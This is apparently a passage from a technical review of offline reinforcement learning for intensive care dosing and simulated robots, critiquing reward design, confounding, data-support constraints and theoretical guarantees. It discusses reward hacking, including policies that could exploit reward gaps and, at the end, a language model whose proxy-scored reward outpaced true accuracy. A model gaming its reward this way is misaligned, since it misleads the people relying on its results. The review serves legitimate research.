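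The correlations with death are weaker evidence, because differences in frailty alone can produce them. Suppose that half of 1,000 patients are frail and 20% of them die, compared with 5% of the others, and that the drugs have no effect on survival. Clinicians' agreement with a policy would have a correlation with death of +0.23 if it were high in the frail half and low in the other half, and −0.23 if the pattern were reversed. Romero-Hernández and Camara report this kind of pattern. Agreement with A rose with the number of other illnesses, and agreement with B fell.

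Gottesman and colleagues demonstrated the problem in sepsis treatment. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the learned policy's, but the same was true for a random policy and for one that never treated anyone, so the pattern was not evidence for the learned policy. For vasopressors, the mortality curves for the three policies were indistinguishable. Because of confounding by severity, almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will agree best with the care of patients who were likely to survive.

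Agreement with policy B was more strongly associated with low pain than agreement with policy A was, even though A was trained only to reduce pain. If these associations showed what the policies would achieve, B would reduce pain more than A, and A would be a poorly trained policy rather than one that relieves pain but reduces survival. Limit violation requires a policy to earn its reward, and the study does not establish that A would.

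Comfort care could explain why opioids, low pain and death occur together, because it often includes opioids for pain and breathlessness, and the patient dies comfortably soon afterwards. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,259 intensive care patients who died at the same Boston hospital in 2019 and 2020. About 70% had orders for comfort measures only. Of all the intensive care patients in the study, 4.4% left for hospice, and many of them probably died within 30 days.

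A reward based only on low pain would score such cases as successes. Romero-Hernández and Camara do not describe removing them, though they acknowledge that the reasons for giving a drug may confound the results. The opioids may not have caused the deaths, since most studies find no link between the doses of these drugs and earlier death, according to *End-of-Life and Palliative Care in a Critical Care Setting*. If comfort care explains A's correlation, B's lower opioid doses could leave frail patients in more pain without saving any of them.

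Propofol contributed heavily to B's association with lower mortality, but randomised trials do not suggest that it reduces deaths. *Propofol and survival* pooled 252 trials and found about a 10% higher relative risk of death with propofol than with the alternatives. *Study protocol for the use of propofol in adult intensive care* cites other pooled analyses that found no difference, so the question remains open. Propofol lowers blood pressure, so doctors may prefer it for patients stable enough to tolerate it, which could explain the association.

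### Stronger tests

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) ran a better version of the agreement test for sepsis treatment in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*. They trained the same learner with four rewards and measured how outcomes changed as clinicians departed from each policy, adjusting for age, organ failure, other illnesses, lactate, ventilator use and a measure of shock. In the same analysis, a random policy had weak or inconsistent associations with outcomes, unlike the random policy that Gottesman and colleagues plotted without adjustment.

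The same adjustment would show how much of A's +0.119 remains among patients with similar burdens of illness. It would not account for patients who deteriorate after admission, because Tan and colleagues adjusted only for patients' condition at the start.

Researchers would also need to exclude each patient's data from the point when comfort care began. *Treatment Limitation and Risk-Adjusted Mortality Benchmarking in 190 Intensive Care Units* found comfort orders within 24 hours in 0.6% of admissions. These patients accounted for only about 5% of deaths, so excluding them alone would probably leave most comfort care in the data.

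The weight on death in the reward also needs testing. In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) trained ventilator policies with six different balances between hourly measurements and final outcomes, then scored each policy under the balances it had not been trained on. Of 17,182 policies that did well at first, 44% did poorly when the balance changed. The sedation study reports results for only two weights on death, zero and ten. Planned follow-up work includes a fuller sensitivity analysis, data from other hospitals and eventually trials with clinicians in control.

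Even if the effect on deaths were confirmed, it would fit the idea of a violated safety limit less well than low glucose does. Death within 30 days is an outcome, known only weeks after the doses and affected by everything that happens in between. A minimum breathing rate, which a program could check every hour, would be a safety limit in the usual sense. Developers could also require that the policy cause no more deaths than clinicians do, but with records alone they would have to estimate how many deaths it would cause, and the same confounding would affect that estimate.

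### Mortality as a reward or as a check

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that mortality should not be in the reward. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent treatment, so the final outcome is weak evidence about any particular dose. They object especially to counting deaths long after discharge, because penalising a learner for a death 60 days later may wrongly teach it that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake.

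Mortality comparisons contain considerable noise. A randomised trial with the usual 80% power would need about 16,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 12% to 11%. Xu and colleagues used data from 7,501 patients for sepsis, 2,168 for ventilation and 857 for dialysis. The sedation study's larger dataset reduces the noise but not the confounding.

Their system, medR, uses mortality to choose among rewards instead. A language model picks about seven important measurements and writes 20 candidate reward functions, each of the form

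$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \lambda\,C(a_t)$$

where Φ scores the patient's physiology and C is a cost that rises with the dose. Φ gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on. The system then tests each candidate on the clinicians' records. One test is whether total reward correlates with a score that combines survival and stable organ function. The others check that the reward does not favour outdated measurements and that it favours improvement with small doses.

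Xu and colleagues compared medR with older rewards by estimating each policy's value from the records. Higher values, meaning closer to zero, are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' own decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Mortality alone | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Physiology alone | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Physiology and mortality | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
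| medR, better of two versions | −12.4 | −18.4 | −34.7 |

The policy trained on mortality alone scored worst of the trained policies in sepsis and ventilation. In dialysis, the uncertainty was too large to tell which reward worked better. These scores do not measure survival, because Xu and colleagues calculated them using a reward that another language model had generated. The mortality-trained policy may therefore have scored worst partly because it was trained for a different goal.

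Among survivors, the mortality-trained sepsis policy matched clinicians' decisions 25.4% of the time, against 27.7% for medR. The gap was about the same across all patients (24.0% against 26.0%), which suggests that the policy departed more from clinicians in general, not that it had failed to learn from successful treatment.

The comparison closest to policies A and B is between a reward based on physiology alone and one that also includes mortality. In ventilation and dialysis, the combined reward added mortality to the same physiological terms, and the estimated values changed little relative to their uncertainty. In sepsis, the combined reward did worse, but it also used a different physiological formula. These results do not show that adding mortality to a pain reward would be a mistake.

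Physiological measurements can also be misleading. *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* describes a drug, 546C88, that resolved shock in more patients with severe sepsis but increased deaths. *Trials in adult critical care that show increased mortality* lists ten randomised trials in which more patients died with the new treatment than with the comparison, including trials of intensive insulin and of efforts to raise oxygen delivery. Rewarding better measurements could therefore favour treatments that increase deaths.

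medR's formula has a gap of its own. Over a whole stay, the physiological terms cancel except at the ends, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). One sepsis reward that Xu and colleagues print halves Φ every 48 hours. With their discount factor of 0.99 and up-to-date measurements, a patient whose record ends alive at hour 72 with a health score of 0.8 contributes 0.14 at the end. A patient who dies at hour 10 with a last score of 0.3 contributes 0.23. If both started in the same condition, the death earns more before dose costs. Xu and colleagues report no policy that exploited this, and the chosen reward's correlation with their survival-based score was a fairly high 0.68. Like the four-hazard audit of the AI Clinician, however, that check covers only situations that arose under clinicians' treatment.

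Romero-Hernández and Camara agree with Xu and colleagues that improving a short-term measurement is not enough. The sedation study in effect used mortality as a check by comparing A's agreement scores with deaths, and A failed that check. The two groups disagree about the remedy. B penalises deaths directly, including those after discharge, whereas Xu and colleagues would look for a better physiological reward. Neither study shows which remedy is better, because neither measures how many patients would survive under its policies. Keeping mortality out of the reward also does not remove confounding, because a check against recorded deaths can favour whatever healthy patients happened to have in common.

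The size of the mortality term may matter more than its presence. When Yousuf and colleagues combined a reward of ±100 for survival or death with their hourly reward for safe measurements, the learner's value estimates had almost no correlation with those measurements (0.04). When they replaced the survival reward with ventilator-free days, which also account for death but distinguish quick recoveries from slow ones, the correlation was 0.37.

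## Sepsis treatment with separate rules for data support and physiology

The AI Clinician and the sedation policies had a single reward, so each goal had to be given a weight or left out. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead kept two physiological limits separate from the reward and added a rule against straying from the records. They also trained versions with only one of these restrictions and with neither, much as in the invented dosing example. Their records come from the same Boston hospital as the AI Clinician's training data. All results for the learned policies come from simulated courses of illness, and no patient was treated on a policy's advice.

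### The reward and the two limits

The data cover 18,923 intensive care stays. Like the AI Clinician, the policy sets fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Its 13 input variables include oxygen saturation, urine output, total fluid received and age. Both treatments are meant to raise blood pressure, but blood pressure is not an input, so the policy cannot respond directly when it is low.

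The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score of organ failure, which runs from 0 to 24, so it gives the most weight to improvements in patients who are already nearly well. A fall in SOFA from 2 to 1 raises the reward by 0.5, while a fall from 12 to 11 raises it by less than 0.008. A policy could therefore raise its average reward by improving the care of mild cases while the sickest patients got worse.

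The limits require an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a urine output of at least 0.5 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per hour. Low urine output can be an early sign of kidney injury. Like other constraints on expected cost, these limits apply to the average across patients.

### How the method works

Yan and colleagues first build a model of patients from the records. Given a patient's state and a pair of doses, the model finds the most similar recorded cases and predicts the next state from what happened in them.

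They then build a classifier, called a guardian, to detect combinations of state and doses that the records barely cover. It estimates the density of recorded cases around each combination and marks the combination as out-of-distribution if the density is below a cutoff. A search sets the cutoff so that a small, chosen share of the recorded combinations falls below it.

Finally, the policy learns by trial and error on the simulated patients. It solves

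$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{such that} \quad V_g^\pi \le \kappa_g, \quad V_{c_1}^\pi \le \kappa_1, \quad V_{c_2}^\pi \le \kappa_2$$

Here V is an expected discounted total in the patient model and r is the reward. The signal g is 1 when the classifier marks a combination as out-of-distribution and 0 otherwise. The cost c₁ records low oxygen, the cost c₂ records low urine output, and each κ is a threshold.

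The first constraint caps visits to poorly recorded situations over the whole course of treatment. If a course includes 0.05 such visits on average, at most 5% of courses can include any. Discounting loosens this limit slightly because later visits count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps, a visit at the last step counts about 83% as much as one at the first, so a discounted cap of 0.05 allows up to about 6% of courses to include a visit.

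### Familiar doses can lead to unfamiliar states

Many pessimistic methods restrict only actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the estimated value of doses that clinicians rarely gave in the recorded states. In their conference slides, Yan and colleagues point out that an action common in the data can still lead to a state outside it.

Suppose clinicians often give 500 millilitres of fluid in four hours but seldom continue for more than a day. A policy that repeats this dose for 20 steps gives 10 litres. Each dose is ordinary, but hardly any recorded patient had such a high total. At that total, CQL has no recorded decisions for comparison, and the patient model has to rely on cases that are not very similar. Small risks at each step also add up. If each step has a 5% chance of leaving the data, 64% of 20-step courses will leave it at least once.

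Yan and colleagues also tested the classifier with CQL, assigning a large negative value whenever the combination of next state and dose was out-of-distribution. The mean reward rose from 93.3 to 110.3, which suggests that restricting actions alone had left room for improvement. But the higher reward for organ function did not come with fewer simulated deaths. Estimated mortality went from 4.9% to 5.5%, a change not much larger than the variation between training runs.

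### Results with each combination of rules

The next table compares four versions that all learned from a patient model. The changes in unsafe states are relative to the clinicians' rate.

| Rules in force | Mean reward | Low-oxygen states | Low-urine states | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.4 | 90.7% more | More | No estimate |
| Limits only | 7.7 | Fewer | Fewer | No estimate |
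| Support rule only | 112.3 | Fewer | 19.0% fewer | 2.32% |
| Both | 111.0 | 49.8% fewer | 19.6% fewer | 1.38% |
| Clinicians' treatment | 73.5 | Baseline | Baseline | 6.32% |

For table entries that read only "fewer", Yan and colleagues give no figure in their text, but they rank the version with both rules ahead of these versions on both measures.

The rewards come from one training run, and four more runs gave nearly the same results. Across all five, the mean reward was between 7.0 and 8.3 without the support rule and between 110.5 and 112.3 with it. The five-run averages were 111.7 with the support rule alone and 111.3 with both rules, so adding the physiological limits barely lowered the reward.

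The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the versions with limits used a different training algorithm, designed for constraints. Also, the version with only the support rule applied it as a large penalty on the reward instead of a cap.

### Why the reward collapsed without the support rule

Removing a rule cannot lower the best reward available in a simulator, because every policy that obeyed the rule is still allowed. The unguarded learners therefore either failed to find good policies or found policies that scored well in training but badly in testing. The second is possible because the two models could differ: Yan and colleagues describe fitting the training model to part of the data and the evaluation model to all of it.

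These policies changed fluid doses far more abruptly than clinicians did. If fluid is in millilitres, as in the AI Clinician's data, the policy with neither rule changed its dose by an average of 167 litres from one four-hour step to the next. The average change was 49 litres for the policy with only the limits and 0.65 litres for clinicians.

The learners may have got stuck at such doses because of how the patient model works. The recorded cases nearest to a 50-litre dose are the most heavily treated patients, who tend to be very ill, so the model predicts a low reward. A 100-litre dose has much the same neighbours and gets much the same prediction, so the learner has little evidence that a smaller dose would be better. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

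The support rule restored the reward, but part of its benefit may have come from keeping doses physically possible. A fixed maximum dose might have achieved some of the same improvement, but the study did not test one. CQL, which only discourages rare doses, already scored well above the clinicians.

Yan and colleagues report only the reward in testing, not the reward that the unguarded learners predicted, so it is also unclear whether the collapse occurred because these learners exploited the data or because they failed to learn.

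### What the limits added

The physiological limits had little effect on reward and mainly changed how often unsafe states occurred. Without the data-support rule, low-oxygen states nearly doubled when the limits were absent and fell when they were applied. That improvement deserves little trust, because the patient model was predicting the effects of doses no patient had ever received. Yan and colleagues could not estimate mortality for either version without the support rule, because the simulated patient courses were too unstable.

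With the support rule in place, adding the physiological limits only slightly increased the reduction in unsafe urine output states, from 19.0% to 19.6%. The gain was in oxygen, but its size is unknown.

The support rule alone also made unsafe states less common. In the invented clinic, a minimum record count alone led to an unsafe dose because the reward and the limit conflicted. In sepsis treatment, the reward and the limits probably agree more often. SOFA includes scores for the lungs and kidneys, so a policy that improves SOFA will often improve oxygen and urine output as well. Clinicians also try to avoid low oxygen and kidney injury, so a policy that stays near their records will tend to avoid them too.

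The experiment is a weak test of an objective that leaves out a safety limit, because the reward already covers the organs that the limits protect. A harder test would involve a harm that SOFA does not measure, such as the disturbed heart rhythm that Jia and colleagues feared sudden changes in vasopressor dose could cause.

One of the study's own safety measures is how often a policy increases treatment when oxygen or urine output is low. The limits-only version scored highest, at 49.6%, even though its 49-litre swings made it obviously unsafe. A policy that raised and lowered doses at random would score about 50%.

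### The 78% reduction in estimated mortality

In Yan and colleagues' best-known result, the version with both rules reduced estimated mortality by 78%, from 6.32% under the clinicians to 1.38%. The support rule alone lowered the estimate to 2.32%, so 81% of the reduction did not depend on the physiological limits.

The estimate is the share of simulated patients who die before the simulation ends. Each simulation lasts 20 four-hour steps, or a little over three days, so a policy that only delayed death would also look better. The short period probably explains why the clinicians' estimate is so far below the 90-day death rate in the AI Clinician's data.

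A more serious problem is that Yan and colleagues used the same type of patient model to train the policy and to evaluate it. If the model wrongly predicts that some treatment saves lives, the policy can learn to use that treatment, and the evaluation will repeat the mistake. The support rule does not correct confounding, and the model cannot adjust for blood pressure, which it omits.

The reward comparison has a similar weakness. The clinicians' mean reward was 73.49 in all five runs, although each run split the patients differently. This suggests that it came from a fixed set of records, not from running the clinicians' decisions through each simulation. Every step adds a positive reward, so if the recorded stays were shorter than the simulated ones, the policies would gain reward just from the extra steps. This may account for some of the published 51% improvement in reward.

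The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, and Yan and colleagues report the same two figures, 78% and 51%, in the abstract on the conference's site. Neither figure is evidence that treated patients would live longer. To test the mortality claim further with existing data, researchers could evaluate the policy with a different kind of model, include blood pressure and lactate, and use records from other hospitals.

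### What the guarantees assume

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy satisfying all the constraints will, with high probability, stay within the data for a set number of steps, meet its safety limits and earn close to the best reward the data support. The proof relies on several assumptions that matter for patients.

- The records must cover every part of the supported region with at least some minimum density. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption in general.
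- The density of the data must vary smoothly, so that similar patients respond similarly to similar doses.
- The recorded variables must be enough to predict the effects of treatment. Hidden severity of illness would break this assumption.

The classifier in the proof describes the supported region with polynomials. These were too slow to compute on a large dataset, so Yan and colleagues used the density estimate in the experiments instead.

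The theorem about the classifier also contains an apparent error that makes it look much stronger than it is. The number of records it requires depends on the gap between two settings for the share of records that the classifier may exclude. With a gap of one percentage point and 95% confidence, the formula in the preprint requires only 13 records, but a different formula in the last line of the proof requires about 15,000. The second formula is the standard result for independent samples, and even that is optimistic here because successive measurements of one patient are not independent.

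The guarantee about safety and reward needs far more data. Its error term depends on estimating a density in 28 dimensions: 13 variables for the current state, 13 for the next and two doses. The term contains

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{28}}}$$

where N is the number of records, δ is the acceptable chance of error and h is the distance over which the method treats cases as similar. With h at 0.5 and δ at 5%, this expression falls to 1 only with about 800 million records. The study had fewer than 400,000 steps. A larger h would reduce this term but increase another, because the method would then treat less similar patients as alike. The theorem shows that the method would work with unlimited suitable data, but it gives no useful bound on the risk to these patients.

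### Heart and lung support with fewer patients

Two later systems are also designed to combine data support with stable physiology, but they use data from far fewer patients and put the physiological goals in the reward.

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents CORMPO, which recommends how to reduce support from a pump that helps a failing heart. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) studies children on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

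| | Yan and colleagues | CORMPO | Paediatric ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 18,923 stays | 379 patients | 78 children |
| Data support | Cap on visits to sparsely recorded states and doses | Penalty that grows as records become sparser | Minimum of 5, 10 or 15 records, otherwise clinicians' habits |
| Physiology | Separate limits | Terms in the reward | Weighted target ranges in the reward |
| Evaluation | Simulated courses of about three days | Simulated courses of six hours | Value estimates from held-out records |

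CORMPO replaces the reward r with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\big[\tau - \log p(s,a)\big]$$

where p is the estimated density of the records and τ is a threshold. Below the threshold, the policy pays a penalty. Above it, the policy gets a bonus, which could lead it to prefer a common pump setting to a slightly rarer but better one. The reward r combines blood pressure, heart rate and the strength of the pulse with a penalty for changing the pump by more than two levels at once. It also favours lowering the pump level while the patient is stable.

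Tumay and colleagues ran the clinicians' recorded decisions through the same simulator as the learned policies, which is fairer than comparing simulated results with patient records. CORMPO's physiological reward was 0.69, against 0.56 for the clinicians. A policy that only imitated clinicians scored 0.35 on weaning, against 0.17 for CORMPO, but its physiological reward was only 0.18. When one reward combines both goals, the choice between these two policies depends on how the goals are weighted, and no separate limit rules out either policy.

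Six hours is also short for patients whose records average 65.5 hours. Tumay and colleagues note that they have few records of unstable patients at low pump levels. A policy that reduced support too quickly would put patients in that state, so the simulator is least reliable about the main danger of weaning. The researchers wrote their own definitions of stability and plan to have intensive care doctors review them.

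The ECMO system controls blood flow and three oxygen settings. It groups similar states into 100 clusters and changes the clinicians' usual choices only among actions with enough records in the cluster. This rule, from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, restricts actions but not states. The system still assigns a child unlike any in the records to the nearest cluster. It also counts records for each control separately, so it could recommend a combination of changes no clinician had made if each change was common enough by itself.

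The ECMO reward includes a target range of 92 to 100% for oxygen saturation, but it is based on changes in stability and doesn't penalise each hour outside the range. The policy loses reward when saturation falls and regains most of it when saturation recovers. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the net penalty for a ten-hour fall followed by full recovery is less than 10% of the initial penalty. A separate term penalises brain injury, which might result from such a fall, but only when clinicians assess the child and find it. The study reports no policy that exploited this.

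A standard learner without the support rule had the highest estimated value, −0.18, but disagreed with the clinicians in 68% of states. Imitation had a value of −4.32 and disagreed in 6%. With a minimum of five records, the constrained policy had a value of −3.04 and disagreed in 20%. Raising the minimum to ten reduced disagreement to 11% and the value to −3.56. The standard learner's high value could reflect better treatment or exploitation of the data, and a value estimated from the same small set of records is not enough to tell which.

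The 78 children provide about 6,200 hours of data. With two thirds used for training, each cluster has about 42 hours on average, often including several from the same child. By the 95% bound from the dosing example, five records without a complication are compatible with a risk of up to 45%, and 15 records with a risk of up to 18%. A higher minimum number of records would leave the policy few decisions to change. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues state that neither their value estimates nor agreement with clinicians establishes clinical safety, and they call for data from other hospitals and direct review by ECMO clinicians before any clinical use.

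## Simulated robots that stay safe under wrong rewards

Yan and colleagues' support rule alone made unsafe states rarer, but their reward may have helped. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) removed that possibility by training simulated robots on useless or backwards rewards. Many of the robots still learned to move without falling. The researchers could run every policy in a simulator, so they measured its true performance directly.

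### Rewards that were zero, random or reversed

Their main experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and three of its robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Each robot should move forward as fast as possible. At each step, the hopper's true reward is

$$r = \mathbf{1}\{\text{upright}\} + \text{forward speed} - 0.001\,\lVert\tau\rVert^2$$

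where τ is the force applied at its joints. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps but ends early if the hopper or walker falls. The half-cheetah's episodes never end early.

Li and colleagues replaced the true reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. Under the negative reward, the hopper loses a point for every step it stays upright and loses more for moving forward. A learner that could run trials would do best by falling immediately, much as the glucose controllers could gain by ending an episode early.

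The researchers trained about 16,000 policies in total, using five algorithms. The table gives results for one algorithm, ATAC, which evaluates a policy using pessimistic value estimates that still fit the data. A score of 0 matches a robot that moves at random, and 100 matches an expert. "Medium" data come from a partly trained robot, and "medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while training a robot to that level.

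| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

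In the first row, the policies trained on the three wrong rewards all stayed up longer than the policy trained on the true reward. The recorded hopper stayed up for 457 steps on average, and the policy trained on the reversed reward stayed up for 998. The policy trained on the true reward stayed up for only 808, possibly because that reward also increases with speed, which makes some risk of falling worthwhile.

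Two choices in the experiment make the results with wrong rewards look better. First, the researchers deleted the falls from the hopper and walker data when they used a wrong reward, but not in the main runs with the true reward. When they deleted the falls and kept the true reward, ATAC's score on the random hopper data rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so much of the wrong rewards' apparent advantage on that dataset came from deleting the falls. Second, they tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward and kept the setting with the best true score in the simulator, which a designer with only the recorded data and a wrong reward could not do.

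### Why staying in the data can mean staying upright

With the falls deleted, every recorded step ends with the hopper upright. Some episodes stop, and the data do not show what comes next. Imitation copies the recorded actions one at a time, including those that lead to these dead ends. A pessimistic learner gives the dead ends a low value, and bootstrapping passes that value back to the steps that lead to them. The learner then chooses actions that keep it in situations the data cover, and in this dataset those actions keep the hopper upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct".

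Pessimism can outweigh a reversed reward. For example, if each upright step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, staying upright forever totals −100. In the researchers' version of ATAC, the values used as training targets can go as low as twice the worst total possible inside the data, or −200 here. If the learner assigns that value to leaving the data by falling, it rates falling as twice as bad as staying upright forever, even though a real fall would end the penalties.

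The same mechanism can favour short episodes. In 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, a good policy finishes quickly. Li and colleagues ended each recording when the arm succeeded, or after 500 steps if it failed, and treated success as a state that lasts forever. On the peg insertion task, imitation succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, and 88%, 83% and 92% with the zero, random and reversed rewards. In the original version of the benchmark, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and the researchers note that such data would generally not have this advantage, so the effect depends partly on how the recordings are ended.

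### The unwritten constraint

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem that nobody wrote down:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c_\mu(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le 0$$

Here r̃ is the reward in the dataset, whether or not it is correct, and the cost c_μ is 1 for any state and action outside the support of the data and 0 otherwise. Yan and colleagues impose an explicit constraint of the same kind by capping visits to situations that appear rarely in the data.

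Their main theorem concludes that a policy trained on a wrong reward will come close to the best possible true return and will rarely leave the data. It needs a large dataset and several other conditions:

- The data cover the situations and actions that the best policy would encounter.
- The algorithm is pessimistic enough to perform well even if rewards outside the data were very low. The paper proves this for nine algorithms, including ATAC.
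- Every policy that stays in the data and does nearly as well as possible on the wrong reward also does well on the true one. Li and colleagues call this a positive bias in the data.
- Leaving the data very slightly does not let a policy gain much more of the written reward.

Positive bias depends on the true reward as well as the data, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward cannot confirm the bias from the data alone. The bias can come from using expert data, because an agent can stay within that data only by acting like the expert, or from a recording process that stops bad episodes early.

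For safety alone, the data don't need a positive bias towards high returns, as long as they contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within those states. The person or machine that produced the data need not have behaved safely. *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, the project's website, gives the example of the medium hopper data, in which the hopper does fall but each recording stops just before it does.

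The guarantee is weaker for long episodes than it sounds, because it limits the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the policy first leaves the data. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, this average would be just under 0.05 for a policy that always left the data at step 300. A bound of 5% would therefore allow that policy, even though it leaves the data in every 1,000-step episode.

### Where the reward still mattered

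The hopper's medium-replay data come from many versions of the robot, so they contain many ways to stay upright. PSPI, a pessimistic algorithm closely related to ATAC, scored 101.4 on these data with the true reward and 31.0 with the reversed one. Both policies stayed upright for the full 1,000 steps. Standing still for a whole episode would score about 31 on this scale, so the second policy had probably learned to stand still, which follows the reversed reward without breaking the unwritten constraint against falling.

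The half-cheetah never falls, so episode length carries no information about how well it ran. On the mixed medium and expert data, ATAC did worse than imitation with every wrong reward. These data contain both mediocre and excellent running, and staying within them does not favour either.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) failed for another reason. On the medium walker data, it scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it scored 2.1. Deleting the falls was enough to cause the failure, so the low scores with the wrong rewards need not reflect sensitivity to the reward. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's value estimates became unstable without records that mark the end of an episode. CQL is not among the nine algorithms in their proofs.

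*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) had already found part of this pattern. It tested four common algorithms with every reward set to zero or to the dataset's average. The algorithms did not need reward information when the data came only from experts, but their performance fell significantly on varied data, such as recordings of an agent travelling through a maze to randomly chosen goals.

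More varied data usually help offline learning because they contain better behaviour for the learner to find. They also give a learner trained on a wrong reward more behaviour to choose from. When the hopper data changed from medium to the more varied medium-replay set, ATAC's score rose from 84.8 to 101.5 with the true reward and fell from 91.5 to 48.1 with the reversed one. More records of the high dose had a similar effect in the dosing example.

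### Safe data without a written limit

A policy trained only on safe behaviour may respect a safety limit that its reward leaves out. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark that records a cost whenever a simulated robot does something unsafe. They deleted every step with a cost, then trained policies with ATAC and PSPI on the ordinary task reward, with no safety limit in the objective.

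ATAC stayed within the benchmark's cost limit on nine of the 16 tasks, and PSPI on six. The best specialised safety algorithms for each task, which were given the full data and the limit, stayed within it on seven. By this measure, removing unsafe records worked about as well as writing the limit into the objective.

However, the limit allows a total cost of about 34 per episode, and the training data contained no cost at all. ATAC's average cost ranged from about 17 to 204, and both ATAC and PSPI exceeded the limit on all four tasks that involved moving in a circle. In theory, a perfectly pessimistic learner with enough safe data should commit almost no violations. One possible reason these algorithms did is that deleting an unsafe step leaves the safe steps just before it, and a neural network may extrapolate across the small gap. Li and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest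 that better filtering might help.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) also studies datasets without unsafe examples, but it makes up for the missing examples by giving the learner a written description of the safety limit. The learner can then at least distinguish dangerous gaps in the data from gaps that exist only because nobody happened to try something harmless.

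### Data that often cross the limit

Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the data because otherwise a policy "can stay within support by falling". If the data included the hopper lying on the ground, pessimism would not steer the policy away from that state. Only the reward could then keep the hopper upright, and a reversed reward would encourage it to fall.

Hospital records are closer to the robot data that includes falls. Clinicians in Festor and colleagues' audit often left very low blood pressure untreated, so a policy can do the same without going outside the support of the data. A stay in intensive care can be short because the patient recovered quickly or because the patient died, so these records have no equivalent of the hopper's rule that a long episode is a good one.

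Li and colleagues warn that the bias in a dataset could also lead offline learning to produce the wrong behaviour even with the right reward, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not correct it. For example, if doctors systematically undertreated one group of patients, a policy that stays close to their records could keep undertreating that group whatever reward it is trained with.

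These experiments also show that a policy can have a good safety record even when its objective is wrong. The medium hopper policy trained on the reversed reward almost never fell and scored 91.5. A developer who saw only those two results would have had no reason to suspect the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training the same algorithm on a deliberately wrong reward, which can reveal how much of a result comes from the data.

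### Conservative training before online training

The unwritten constraint lasts only as long as the learner depends on fixed data. If the hopper with the reversed reward then learned by trial and error, it could try falling and discover that a fall ends the penalties. Li and colleagues did not test this, but in a related study of language models, *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more conservative offline training led to more reward hacking in later online training.

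They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using a method called direct preference optimisation. A setting β controls how strongly this method keeps the model close to its starting point, and they used values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Each resulting model then practised on school mathematics problems. Three smaller models, trained on the same kind of preference data, scored its answers, and their average score served as the reward. The true measure was the share of correct final answers. At each step t, the researchers calculated a gap:

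$$G(t) = \frac{\text{proxy}(t)}{|\text{proxy}(0)|+\varepsilon} - \frac{\text{true}(t)}{|\text{true}(0)|+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gap is positive when the average score has outpaced accuracy, each relative to its starting level. The measure of damage adds up the positive gaps over the run and ignores the negative ones. It came to 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

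The paper's measurements contradict its explanation of the damage. Its introduction and conclusion attribute the damage to answers far from the data that trained the scoring models, where the scores would be unreliable. But the average distance from those data fell from about 0.175 at the lowest β to 0.163 at the highest, so the most conservative model's answers were the closest.

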